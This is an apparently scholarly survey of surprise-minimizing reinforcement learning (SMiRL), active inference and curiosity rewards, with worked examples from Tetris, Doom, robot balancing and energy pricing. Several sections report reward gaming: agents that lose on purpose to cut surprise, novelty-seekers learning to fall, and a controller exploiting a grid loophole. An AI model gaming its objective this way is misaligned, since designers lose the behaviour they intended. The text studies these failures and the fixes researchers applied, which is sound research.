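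In Mountain Car, a car earns reward only when it reaches its goal, and random driving rarely gets it there. The agent with the information term reached the goal in its first episode and kept reaching it, while an agent using the same method without the term usually failed. Plots of 20 episodes show that the agent with the term visited almost every combination of position and speed. The reward-only agent stayed in the region that random actions can reach, because without a known reward to aim for it had no reason to go elsewhere. It ended up nearly as confined as the occupant of a dark room, although it was not seeking predictability.

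The information term gave little benefit in Cup Catch, where random actions are enough to find the reward, and all the agents levelled off after about 20 episodes. In Half Cheetah, a simulated runner that receives frequent reward, the agent did substantially better than soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time, had done after 100 episodes. But soft actor-critic does not learn a model of its environment, so the comparison does not isolate the value of curiosity. When controlling an ant-like robot in a maze with no reward, the agent covered more ground in 35 episodes than one acting at random. These results come from only four or five training runs per task, and random action is a weak baseline for exploration. They show that an agent can use information gain to explore, which earlier agents had also done with a separately added bonus.

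Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, found the opposite behaviour in agents that were supposed to be curious. They built a deep active inference agent piece by piece and tested it on dSprites, a task in which the agent sees images of simple shapes and chooses among four actions. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three rules for selecting actions. Only the agents that maximized reward solved the task.

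To see why, Champion and colleagues compared two otherwise identical agents, one maximizing reward and the other minimizing expected free energy. The second agent's network for predicting the next state was confident only in its predictions for the action "down". The researchers infer that the agent always chose "down" and so gathered too little data about the other actions. The reward-maximizing agent kept choosing left and right, which let it solve the task. The evidence for the collapse is the network's pattern of confidence and an explanation of how it could arise.

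According to that explanation, the two agents differed only in the epistemic term, which in this implementation rewarded the agent when its prediction of the next state closely matched its estimate after seeing the next image. By repeating a single action, the agent learned to predict the consequences well, and the gap between prediction and estimate shrank. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the average for each of the others was negative. Information gain measures the gap between beliefs before and after an observation, so a term that rewards a smaller gap discourages learning, and repeating one action became the agent's equivalent of staying in a dark room. Giving the term the wrong sign, or computing it from networks that the agent can bring into agreement, may produce an agent that avoids information even though the theory predicts a curious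 one.

Champion and colleagues also reviewed an earlier agent, which Millidge published in 2020. Its mathematics includes a hidden state but its code does not, and the code appears to use the squared error of the predicted observation as the "intrinsic value". As Champion and colleagues write the formula, the agent adds this error to a cost that it minimizes, so it would tend to avoid outcomes it predicts badly. The agent nevertheless solved CartPole, the task of keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. This is weak evidence for curiosity, because an agent that preferred predictable outcomes would also have a reason to keep the pole upright.

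Champion and colleagues left open which formulation of epistemic value is right for deep agents. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, they propose computing the information gain entirely from the agent's forecast, by comparing its predicted beliefs before and after an observation. They expect this to prevent the collapse, since repeating a familiar action would then earn no credit for information. The paper is theoretical and does not train an agent to test the remedy.

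## SMiRL: a reinforcement learning reward for familiar states

The deep agent that kept choosing "down" on the dSprites task seems to have sought predictability because of a flaw in its score. Berseth, Geng and colleagues made predictability the whole reward in *SMiRL* (2019, revised 2021). Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states that resemble those it has already visited. Berseth (2020) explains the motive in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*. Novelty-seeking agents do well in video games, where little happens unless the player looks for it. In the real world, weather, decay and other agents supply more than enough novelty, and the hard part is keeping things steady.

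### The training loop

SMiRL has two parts that learn at different speeds. A density model estimates how probable each state is, given what has happened so far in the current episode. A policy chooses actions and improves over many episodes.

1. An episode begins, and the agent discards its old density model and starts a new one.
2. The policy chooses an action, using the current state, the density model's parameters and the number of steps taken so far.
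3. The environment moves to a new state s.
4. The agent receives the reward log p(s), where p is the density model as it stood before s arrived.
5. The agent adds s to its record of the episode and refits the model, choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

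The density model resets at the start of each episode, so an agent that became familiar with one part of the world in one episode has no particular preference for it in the next. Only the policy carries over, so across episodes the agent learns how to make its surroundings familiar.

### The two rooms with a refitted model

In the two-room example, an agent always observes darkness in one room and sees one of eight equally likely observations in the other. A model fitted only to past observations would assign zero probability, and therefore infinite surprise, to anything new. To avoid this, the agent begins with one pseudo-count, an imaginary earlier sighting, for each of the nine possible observations. After n steps in the dark, darkness has a count of n + 1 out of a total of n + 9, while each of the other eight observations still has a count of 1.

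| Dark steps so far | Surprise of darkness (bits) | Surprise of any lively observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 23 | 0.42 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 6.77 |

The agent starts with no preference between the rooms. After seven dark steps, a lively observation is four times as surprising as darkness, and after a hundred, its surprise is 6.8 bits. Over those hundred dark steps, the refitting agent accumulates 38 bits of surprise, compared with 664 for the agent with the fixed model. Over a hundred steps in the lively room, the refitting agent accumulates about 313 bits on average.

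If the agent considers only its next observation, it stays in whichever room it enters first, because that room's observations are the only ones whose counts have grown. An agent that plans further ahead may move. For example, suppose it has made seven lively observations, all different. Another lively observation would carry 3.1 bits of surprise on average, and darkness would carry 4. Over the next three steps, the expected total is 9.4 bits for staying and 9.7 for moving to the dark room. Over four steps, it is 12.5 for staying and 11.9 for moving, because darkness becomes less surprising with each repetition. A SMiRL agent that plans four steps ahead therefore goes into the dark room and has no reason to leave.

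SMiRL differs most from active inference in that its agent starts with no prior preferences and comes to prefer the states it has met. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) treats SMiRL as a working version of the idea that organisms minimize long-term surprise, but without "phenotypic priors", the expectations an organism has because of the kind of creature it is. Defenders of active inference use these priors to answer the dark-room objection. Without them, the paper argues, the reward draws an agent towards inactive, low-entropy situations, and SMiRL avoids this only because its designers use it in unstable environments.

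### What the reward bounds

The argument for the reward uses the earlier split of average surprise into entropy and mismatch. Because the mismatch is never negative, the average surprise at step t under a density model p is at least the entropy of the states that the policy reaches at that step over many episodes. Summed over the steps of an episode, the average surprise is therefore at least the sum of these entropies. An agent that increases its SMiRL reward lowers this upper bound on the entropy of the states it visits, much as lowering variational free energy lowers an upper bound on surprise. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this objective alongside its opposite, in which the agent maximizes the summed entropy and earns −log p(s).

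However, the derivation treats p as the same model in every episode, whereas SMiRL fits p to each episode's own past, so the upper bound can fail. Suppose an agent begins every episode in one of eight coloured rooms, chosen at random, and stays there for a hundred steps. Across episodes, the colour at each step has an entropy of 3 bits, so the entropies sum to 300 bits. But within an episode the agent soon learns its room's colour. If its model starts with one pseudo-count per colour, its total surprise is only 35 bits, far below the 300 bits it is supposed to bound from above.

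The average total surprise still has a weaker lower bound, the entropy of the whole sequence of states. The same argument proves it, because multiplying the model's successive predictions gives a probability for the sequence. In the coloured rooms this entropy is 3 bits, because the only uncertainty is which room the agent starts in. SMiRL therefore rewards an agent for settling down within each episode, even if it settles somewhere different each time.

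### Why the policy needs to see the model

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything from the past that affects future states and rewards. The SMiRL reward breaks this assumption if the policy's only input is the current room. The penalty for darkness falls from 3.17 bits on the first step to 1 bit on the eighth, although the room looks identical, so the policy's input doesn't explain the change in reward.

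Berseth and colleagues restore the Markov property by giving the policy an enlarged state (s, θ, t), where s is the ordinary state, θ contains the density model's parameters and t is the number of steps so far. The reward for the next state depends only on that state and θ. The next θ depends only on the next state, the old θ and t, so the agent can calculate it without looking back through the episode.

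The step count matters because it determines how much one new observation changes the model. A model that gives darkness a probability of ½ might be based on 8 dark observations out of 16 or on 8,000 out of 16,000. One more dark observation raises the probability to 0.53 in the first case and barely changes it in the second. A policy that receives θ but not t cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot choose whether to change the model based on how many observations that would take.

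Berseth describes two ways for an agent to earn this reward. It can visit states that are already familiar, or it can visit states that change its model so that later states become familiar. He credits the second way with producing the complex behaviour. An agent can plan to use the second way only if it can anticipate changes in its own model.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, tested the same remedy on exploration rewards, including the SMiRL reward with its sign reversed, under a Gaussian model. In a maze, agents that could see the model's mean and variance covered more ground than agents that could not, averaged over six training runs. In a related test with a reward based on visit counts, the remedy helped even policies with a built-in memory, which could in principle have kept the counts themselves. This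 is indirect evidence for SMiRL because these agents were rewarded for seeking surprise, but with either sign the reward depends on changing statistics that the agent may not see.

### Tetris boards and Gaussian readings

A table of counts is impossible when there are too many states to list. Even a small Tetris board has more arrangements than an agent could ever visit. Berseth and colleagues therefore give each cell of the board its own probability and treat the cells as independent. Let sᵢ be 1 if cell i is filled and 0 if it is empty, and let ρᵢ be the share of the episode's states so far in which it was filled. The reward is

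r = Σ [sᵢ ln ρᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − ρᵢ)],

the log-probability of a set of independent yes-or-no outcomes, known as a Bernoulli model. If a cell has been filled a tenth of the time, finding it empty earns −0.11 and finding it filled earns −2.30. Berseth reports that as a game goes on, the model comes to expect blocks only in the bottom row. Blocks higher up then cost reward, and the agent has a reason to clear rows.

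SMiRL's density model treats cells as independent. If a board alternated between a pattern and its exact opposite, every cell would be filled half the time and the model would give the board the lowest possible average reward, even though the next board would be easy to predict. The model also ignores the order in which states occur. A lamp that runs through eight colours in a fixed sequence produces 3 bits of surprise per step under SMiRL's frequencies, but none for an agent that predicts each colour from the last. SMiRL therefore penalizes predictable change as well as disorder, so it discourages variety more than the theories of the brain that inspired it do.

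For readings that vary continuously, such as the brightness of points in a shrunken image from the video game Doom or the joint positions of a simulated humanoid, the researchers use an independent Gaussian for each dimension. With mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ calculated from the episode so far, the reward is

r = −Σ [ln σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)].

This leaves out a constant of about 0.92 per dimension, which is the same whatever the agent does.

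When the model is a table of probabilities, the highest possible reward is zero, for an observation with probability one. The Gaussian reward has no upper limit, because a probability density can exceed one. When a reading equals the mean, the second term is zero and the reward is −ln σ.

| Standard deviation | Reward at the mean, per dimension | Reward for a reading 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.005 |
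| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −45.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −4,993 |

Each tenfold drop in σ adds 2.3 to the reward at the mean, without limit, so a program has to keep σ from reaching zero. With a hundred dimensions, an agent that keeps every reading steady to within 0.01 can receive about 460 a step. The last column shows that staying still also increases the penalty for moving later. A movement of 0.1 barely lowers the reward at σ = 1, but lowers it by 50 at σ = 0.01.

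### Paying early for calm later

An agent that maximized the Gaussian reward one step at a time would freeze wherever it was. But a SMiRL agent maximizes its total reward over an episode, so it can accept some surprise now to reach calmer states later. Berseth gives the example of an agent that builds a house in changeable weather. Building takes it through unfamiliar states, but the house then shields it from storms.

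A simple example shows how long an agent may have to wait for shelter to increase its total reward. The agent observes only temperature, on an arbitrary scale. Outdoors, the reading varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a shelter, it stays near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An agent that remains outdoors receives a reward of about 1.8 per step. If another agent goes indoors after ten steps, its first indoor reading is ten standard deviations from the mean and gives a reward of about −48. Its reward then recovers slowly because a single Gaussian is fitted to both sets of readings, and the outdoor ones keep σ large until indoor readings far outnumber them. The sheltered agent starts to receive more reward per step about 370 steps into the episode, and its total catches up after about 1,100 steps.

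An agent that weights all rewards in a 2,000-step episode equally should therefore go indoors. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a reward 360 steps away keeps only about 3% of its value, and the agent should stay outside.

Berseth and colleagues built a game called HauntedHouse around this kind of trade-off. Enemies chase the agent but cannot enter a safe room, which lies beyond doors whose positions change each episode. The agent has to experience more surprise on the way to the room than it would by staying where it is, which the researchers describe as delayed gratification.

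Planning further ahead can lead an agent to a dark room as well as to a shelter, though. In the two-room example, the agent that planned four steps ahead left the lively room for the dark one. An agent with a long horizon will accept more surprise in the short term to reach a calmer place, and the environment determines whether the calmest reachable place takes any skill to maintain.

### Learned representations

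Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor measure of familiarity because most pixels can change while the view looks much the same to a person. For such cases, Berseth and colleagues add a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The density model then scores the codes instead of the images.

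One episode has too few images to train the network, so the network keeps learning across episodes. The agent still fits a new Gaussian to the codes in each episode. The policy receives that Gaussian's means and variances along with the step count, but not the network's parameters.

In this variant, the same image can have different codes in two episodes while the network is still learning, and so earn different rewards. The enlarged state does not include the information needed to account for the difference. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note this kind of drift in many exploration rewards that depend on a network in training. The bound now applies to the entropy of the codes, so if the network gives two different scenes the same code, the agent can switch between them without losing reward.

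### Seeding the model

The designer can steer a SMiRL agent by adding chosen states to its record before the episode starts, without changing the reward formula. The agent treats these states as its own past, so reaching similar ones earns a high reward from the first step. Berseth and colleagues seeded the Tetris agent with a picture of a board, either a box or a checkerboard, and it arranged the falling blocks to resemble the picture. They used the same method with a simulated walking humanoid. The agent imitates the examples without seeing the actions that produced them, because the reward depends only on states.

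Seeding gives SMiRL the prior preferences it otherwise lacks, but experience can outweigh them. Suppose a designer wants the two-room agent to live in the lively room and seeds its model with ten sightings of each lively observation. At first, darkness carries 6.5 bits of surprise and a lively observation 3.0. As with the counting agent locked in the dark, the preference wears off, here after ten dark steps. An agent that can plan 33 or more steps ahead will go into the dark from the start, because the extra surprise early on is smaller than the later reduction. With a larger seed, the agent must plan further ahead before it chooses the dark, but as long as each new observation carries the same weight as a seeded one, an agent that plans far enough ahead still ends up there.

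## What SMiRL agents learned in unstable environments

A SMiRL agent that plans far enough ahead goes into a dark room if it can reach one. Berseth and colleagues therefore tested their method in environments where stable conditions are hard to find. In an early version of *SMiRL*, they concede that without disruptions "mere inaction would otherwise suffice" to keep conditions steady. They justify their choice of tests by arguing that the standard benchmarks of the time were unrealistically static, with only the agent causing change.

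### What makes an environment unstable

In an unstable environment, disorder grows unless the agent acts skilfully to limit it. Its rules stay the same, but random disturbances can occur in any state. A surprise-minimizing agent therefore has to look for states that are easy to preserve.

Tetris shows how an unstable environment rules out idleness. In the SMiRL experiments, the board is four squares wide and ten high, and each piece covers three squares. The agent chooses a column and an orientation for every piece. If it never completes a row, each row holds at most three filled squares and the board at most 30, so an eleventh piece cannot fit. Over a hundred pieces, the agent has to keep clearing rows or it will lose repeatedly.

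To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compare three agents. One acts at random. Another uses random network distillation (RND), a novelty-seeking method that trains a neural network to imitate a fixed, random one and rewards the agent where the imitation is still poor, which is mostly in unfamiliar states. The last uses SMiRL. If H is the entropy of the states an agent visits, the relative entropy gap is

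gap = [H(RND) − H(random)] + [H(SMiRL) − H(random)].

In a static environment, a random agent sees little variety, so RND can add a lot and SMiRL can remove only a little, and the gap is positive. In an unstable environment, even a random agent sees great variety, so RND can add little and SMiRL can remove a lot, and the gap is negative. *SMiRL* reports the gap for Tetris and three Atari games.

| Game | Relative entropy gap |
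|---|---|
| Assault | −45.6 |
| Tetris | −10.4 |
| RiverRaid | 0.3 |
| Berzerk | 14.3 |

By this measure, Assault and Tetris are unstable, RiverRaid is balanced, and Berzerk is closer to the static games that suit novelty-seekers. The sign of each entropy change is more informative than its size, because a state described by more numbers can have a larger entropy. The paper's figures for the Doom task TakeCover are also inconsistent, since one table gives the change under RND as −1.2, while the raw entropies in another give +1.2.

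An environment can have a negative gap and still contain a dark room. Suppose a random agent in the two-room example spends half its time in the dark, which gives its observations an entropy of 2.5 bits. A novelty-seeker that sees all nine observations equally often reaches 3.17 bits, and a SMiRL agent that sits in the dark reaches 0. The gap is 0.67 − 2.5 = −1.83 bits, so the two rooms count as an unstable environment even though the agent can succeed there by doing nothing. The measure shows that an agent can reduce entropy, but not whether doing so takes skill. It also depends on how well RND and SMiRL learned, so a designer cannot use it to predict where SMiRL will work.

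### Clearing rows and dodging fireballs

In Tetris, the researchers trained each kind of agent without a task reward, then counted how many rows it cleared and how often its pieces reached the top. After 2,000 epochs, the SMiRL agents played almost perfectly and did not lose. They performed about as well as an "oracle" agent trained directly on the task reward. The researchers ran each method five times with different random seeds.

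The agent has no concept of a row or a score, but clearing rows keeps the upper squares empty, which is likely under the density model it has learned. If each of the 32 squares above the bottom two rows has been filled a tenth of the time, the reward is −3.4 when all of them are empty and −25.3 when ten are filled.

Four years later, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, from Berseth's group, repeated the Tetris result in a longer game. In results averaged over five runs, surprise-minimizing agents consistently survived the full 200 steps, and they learned from their own reward more readily than other agents learned from the task reward. The comparison somewhat favors SMiRL, because its agents get feedback on every piece, while the task reward was zero on every step except a losing one, when it was −100.

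In the Doom task TakeCover, the agent is in a room where enemies appear over time and throw fireballs, and it can move only left or right. It sees the last four greyscale images from its own viewpoint, but its density model uses only one frame, shrunk to 10 by 13 pixels. The researchers measured how often fireballs hit the agent. SMiRL agents learned to dodge almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They did better when surprise was calculated from the codes of a variational autoencoder, the image-compressing network described earlier.

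The SMiRL reward does not include damage, so the agents must have learned to dodge fireballs because a hit makes the picture unusual. If brightness at each of the 130 points usually varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, an explosion that shifts every point by 0.3 lowers the reward by about 585. A harmless flash that changed the picture as much would lower the reward by the same amount, so the agents would presumably avoid that too.

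### Balancing and hopping

The other main tests used a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a plane. The agent sets target positions for the joints and observes joint rotations and the speeds of the body parts. A fall meant that anything but the feet touched the ground or that the robot dropped five metres or more. The researchers ran each method three times in each of the following situations.

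- On the cliff, the robot starts at the edge in a random pose, moving forward at one metre per second.
- On the treadmill, the surface carries it backwards at the same speed.
- On the pedestal, it stands on a thin column while random forces push it and boxes of random sizes fly at it.

In all three environments, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes in which the robot fell. At the cliff, the robot learned to brace against the ground and steady itself at the edge. On the treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on the moving surface for longer. On the pedestal, it learned to stay on top reliably.

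These behaviours require different amounts of control. The robot at the cliff needs skill only briefly, because once it has stopped moving it can hold still, in a state quite like a dark room. On the treadmill the robot has to keep moving, because standing still carries it backwards. The pedestal requires the most control, since the robot has to react to new disturbances as they arrive. The pedestal and treadmill results are therefore stronger evidence against the dark-room objection than the cliff result, though three runs per method is a small sample.

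### Why novelty-seekers fail in the same places

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with RND and with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards an agent when it predicts the results of its actions badly. In Tetris, agents trained with either novelty-seeking method made a growing number of distinct block patterns instead of clearing the blocks, and their scores fell as training went on. They also got worse with training in TakeCover. Berseth reports that ICM made the robot jump off the cliff, and that on the treadmill the robot rolled around, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

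These environments have many more ways to fail than to stay safe. A robot that stays upright keeps seeing similar joint angles and speeds, while each fall can take a different course. A robot rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states therefore learns to fall, and it keeps earning reward because it doesn't quickly run out of new ways to fall. The novelty-seeking agents did what they were rewarded for and failed only at the task, for which they received no reward. SMiRL's reward for familiar states happened to favor the behavior the task required.

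That agreement depends on the environment, as the positive gap for Berzerk suggests. SMiRL can also do worse than a novelty-seeking agent in a disordered environment. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* compared SMiRL with RND, a novelty-seeker, in a game of catching randomly moving butterflies. Averaged over fifteen runs, RND caught 3.26 butterflies per episode and SMiRL caught 2.71.

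SMiRL and curiosity can also work together. ICM's reward depends on how well the agent predicts what will happen next, while SMiRL's depends on how familiar a state is within the episode, so an agent can learn from both at once. On the treadmill, the robot trained with SMiRL alone had difficulty learning to walk. Adding ICM gave it more varied attempts to learn from, and it walked better and stayed on longer. On the pedestal, adding curiosity sped up learning, but final performance was similar to SMiRL alone.

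### Losing on purpose

The appendix to *SMiRL* reports two shortcuts that the agents found and the researchers then closed. In Doom, the agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, so the researchers turned on the game's "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces to lose early, so the researchers let the board reset while the episode continued, and losing no longer helped the agents. They also ran the humanoid tasks without early resets.

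The Tetris reward is never positive, so the agents had the same incentive to quit early as an agent stuck in the lively room. A simplified game in which every piece is a straight bar of three squares shows how strong that incentive can be. One agent stands its bars upright in adjacent columns, so every fourth piece completes three rows and empties the board. Another lays every bar flat in the same three columns, which fills the board in ten pieces without completing a row. Both agents start with a record of one empty board, plus one imaginary sighting of each square filled and one of it empty. The totals below are in natural units.

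| What the agent does | Pieces played | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Clears rows for the whole episode | 100 | 688 |
| Stacks to the top, and the episode ends | 10 | 212 |
| Stacks to the top, and a new game starts each time | 100 | 1,605 |

In Tetris, if losing ends the episode, an agent that only stacks pieces accumulates less than a third as much surprise as one that clears rows. If the board resets and the episode continues, the stacking agent accumulates more than twice as much. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so which agent is better at minimizing surprise depends on the researchers' rule for when an episode ends.

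Adding a constant to every reward would also remove the incentive, but here the constant would have to exceed 5.3 per piece, and a designer would first have to estimate how surprising good play is. Continuing the episode doesn't require that estimate.

In Tetris and Doom, the agents' active control seems to have depended on these fixes. With the original rules, agents trained on the SMiRL reward learned to escape the unstable environment by losing. The fixes removed this solution, which was easier to learn than clearing rows or dodging, but the agents still had to discover those skills themselves.

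In god mode the agent cannot die, so it cannot be dodging to save its life. This makes the result clearer evidence that visual surprise alone can teach avoidance, but weaker evidence that SMiRL produces self-preservation. Natural selection would work against animals that reduced their surprise by dying, because they would leave no offspring. SMiRL has no equivalent pressure unless the designer adds one.

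### The haunted house

In HauntedHouse, the game with a safe room beyond moving doors, the agent sees only the area around it. Berseth and colleagues found that a trained agent would search for the doors. It experienced more surprise at the start of an episode than an agent that did not go to the safe room, but much less once it was safe. Since the doors move, the agent could not memorize a route. It learned to look for the doors because finding them would make the rest of the episode less surprising.

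However, the agent found the safe room only when the researchers added an exploration bonus that was larger for states it had seldom visited. The "delayed gratification" of the trained policy therefore depended partly on a reward for novelty. SMiRL can make a calm room valuable to an agent after the agent has experienced it, but it gives the agent no reason to search for a room it has never reached, and the early steps of the search lower its reward. The researchers acknowledge that SMiRL doesn't encourage exploration any more than other rewards do.

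The safe room is also a sort of dark room. The agent needs skill to reach it, but little happens there and the agent has little to do. HauntedHouse therefore shows that a surprise-minimizing agent can learn a complicated route to a quiet place, but not that it prefers activity to quiet.

### Surprise as an extra reward

In many practical settings, a designer already has a task reward and wants the agent to learn faster or more safely. The SMiRL reward can then serve as an addition,

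combined reward = task reward + α × SMiRL reward,

where the weight α sets how much familiarity counts. An agent in a quiet but useless state would forgo the task reward, which gives it a reason to leave the dark room if α is small enough.

Berseth and colleagues also added the SMiRL reward to the task reward in another Doom task, DefendTheLine, in which enemies approach and the player has limited ammunition. The task reward is 1 for each step survived. Over five runs, agents trained with both rewards learned substantially faster than agents with only the task reward or with a novelty bonus from ICM or RND.

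They also taught the simulated robot to walk at one metre per second. The task reward was exp(−1.5v²), where v is the difference between the robot's speed and the target. A robot walking at the target speed earns 1 per step, and one standing still earns about 0.22. In three runs per method, adding SMiRL reduced the number of falls during training and increased the task reward. It helped more when the researchers seeded the density model with eight examples of walking, each 256 steps long. Falling less during training matters for a physical robot, which can break before it learns to walk. The SMiRL reward can discourage many kinds of fall without the designer having to describe each one.

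A test on unfamiliar game levels gave more mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) used two games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent crosses platforms to reach a coin, and in BossFight, it dodges lasers and tries to destroy an enemy ship. Agents trained on a limited set of levels and then played levels drawn from the full range. Chen fitted the density model to recent images from many episodes, whereas SMiRL starts a new model for each episode, so the two methods differed in what counted as familiar.

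With a Gaussian model, the extra reward raised test scores in BossFight throughout testing. In CoinRun, it lowered training scores and left test scores about the same. A variational autoencoder helped the CoinRun agent learn its training levels faster but did not improve its results on new levels, which Chen suspects was due to overfitting. The results may differ between the games because BossFight has a fairly static background and is mostly about avoiding danger. In CoinRun, the background shifts whenever the agent moves, so the surprise penalty could discourage the movement needed to reach the coin. Two games are too few to test this explanation. Chen also found that agents performed poorly when the surprise reward dominated.

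### Setting energy prices

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied SMiRL outside games and robots, to energy pricing in a simulated office building. Each step is one day. The agent sees what the utility charges and sets its own prices for the workers, who shift their consumption to reduce their costs. The task reward depends on the logarithm of what the building pays the utility. The SMiRL reward is based on a separate Gaussian fitted to consumption in each hour, so the agent gets more reward when people use energy in much the same way from day to day.

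Two controllers learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one from the combined reward and the other from the task reward alone. Both reached the same energy reward, but the one with SMiRL took about 50,000 steps, while plain PPO took about 110,000. The SMiRL controller's energy consumption was also steadier during training.

The result depended heavily on the weight.

| Weight of the SMiRL reward | Result compared with plain PPO |
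|---|---|
| 0.01 | No significant benefit |
| About 0.12 | Same final reward in roughly half the steps |
| 0.25 and above | Worse, settling on a poorer final reward |

The logarithms in the two rewards may explain why the useful range of weights is narrow. Halving the energy bill changes the task reward by 0.69. Halving the standard deviation of consumption in one hour raises the unweighted SMiRL reward by the same amount on average. At a weight of 0.12, halving the standard deviation in about eight hours therefore adds as much reward as halving the bill. At 0.25, four hours are enough. The SMiRL reward also has no upper limit, whereas the bill can fall only so far. A controller that posted the same unhelpful prices every day would be like an agent that stays in a dark room. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much surprise minimization may hinder exploration.

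Arnold and colleagues used SMiRL because people in aggregate are predictable, not, as in Tetris, because the environment would fall into disorder if left alone. They expected a preference for steady consumption to help the controller find the regularities sooner, and the faster learning fits that idea. But the comparison comes from a simulation with simplified workers, and they tuned the SMiRL weight on the same simulation.

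### Can familiarity guard against a badly specified reward?

Designers often write rewards that leave out something they care about, and a capable agent may exploit the omission. Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimization might reduce this problem "by disincentivizing any unusual behavior that likely deviates from what the reward designer intended". They leave testing this idea to future work.

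The energy study gives a small example of the difficulty. Its task reward included the building's electricity bill but not the strain on the grid. The controller with SMiRL learned to move people's consumption to just before the expensive hours, creating a sharp peak. It eliminated consumption during the expensive hours by step 80,000, while plain PPO took until about step 120,000. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings produced them. They attribute the problem to what the simulation leaves out, and propose changing the task reward so that demand spreads across the cheaper hours.

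SMiRL did not create the loophole, but it did not discourage the controller from using it either, and the controller found it sooner with SMiRL. SMiRL compares a state with the agent's own past, not with what the designer expected. Once the peak occurs every day, it is familiar, and departing from it lowers the reward. The extra reward can discourage accidents, because these vary, but it favours an exploit that works the same way each time.

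The Tetris agents that lost on purpose were exploiting the SMiRL reward, so adding it to a task reward can also introduce a loophole. Seeding the density model with examples of intended behaviour, as in the walking task, would bring the states it rates as likely closer to what the designer considers normal. But in any seeded model, the agent's own experience can outweigh the examples.

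## Hiding from what cannot be predicted

The SMiRL agent in Tetris sees every square of the board, so it can get an orderly view only by keeping the board orderly. In the Doom task TakeCover, the agent sees only what is in front of it, but it can't turn its back on the enemies because it can only move left or right. An agent that can turn around or leave can reduce surprise more easily by doing so. The disorder then continues out of sight without lowering the agent's reward.

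Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, point out that even a chaotic environment can contain a dark room. If it has one small quiet place, an agent can minimize surprise "simply by hiding in this room and refusing to make meaningful observations". To prevent this, they score the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, including the parts it cannot see, instead of its observations. Four of the researchers had also worked on SMiRL.

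### Disorder out of sight

Let S be the state of the environment and X what the agent observes. For any such pair,

H(S) = H(X) + H(S|X) − H(X|S).

H(S|X) is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation, and H(X|S) is the noise in the agent's senses. If the senses are noiseless, the disorder of the environment, H(S), is the disorder the agent sees, H(X), plus the disorder it does not see, H(S|X). An agent that minimizes the surprise of its observations reduces only H(X), and it can do so by moving disorder out of view, which raises H(S|X).

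Suppose a particle jumps at random among four cells, so its position has an entropy of 2 bits. If an agent watches the particle, the agent's observations have 2 bits of entropy and leave no uncertainty about the position. If the agent sits in an empty room next door, the particle moves just as randomly, but the agent's observations have no entropy and it has 2 bits of uncertainty about the position.

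In *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) studied this gap for agents with the opposite goal, visiting as many states as possible. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment that an agent sees only in part.) They prove that the entropy of the states S is at least H(X) − H(X|S), where X stands for the observations. This lower bound helps an agent that seeks varied states, but a surprise minimizer would need an upper bound. In their extreme case, every state produces the same observation, so the observations have zero entropy even if the entropy of the states is high.

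Rhinehart and colleagues make a related criticism of the free energy principle. Friston and colleagues argued in 2010 that the entropy of an organism's sensory signals limits the entropy of the hidden states of its environment. According to Rhinehart and colleagues, the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between states and observations, which no agent with a limited view has. The criticism applies more strongly to an animal's surroundings than to its body. An animal may sense the state of its body well enough through signals such as hunger, but it may not sense a predator behind it.

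### Avoiding, watching and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with an agent in an outdoor environment that has trees, changing weather and a goat. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes unsure where the goat is. The agent's next action depends on which entropy it minimizes.

- If it minimizes the entropy of its next observation, it goes where plants, animals and weather vary least. It avoids the goat.
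- If it minimizes the entropy of its current belief about the world, it looks for the goat and keeps track of it. It has no reason to interfere with a goat whose movements it can predict.
- If it minimizes the entropy of its beliefs pooled over time, it has to know where the goat is and also keep it there. It finds the goat, builds a fence around it, and later builds a house where the weather changes little.

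To state the last objective exactly, let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t and let q̄ be the average of these beliefs over an episode. Rhinehart and colleagues call q̄ the latent visitation. Its entropy has two parts:

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of D(qₜ‖q̄).

The first part measures how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the second measures how much its beliefs change during the episode. Watching the goat reduces only the first, while fencing it in reduces both.

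The table gives the long-run values of the objectives, in bits, for the particle with four cells and for a particle that visits the cells in a fixed order. The values exclude the first few steps.

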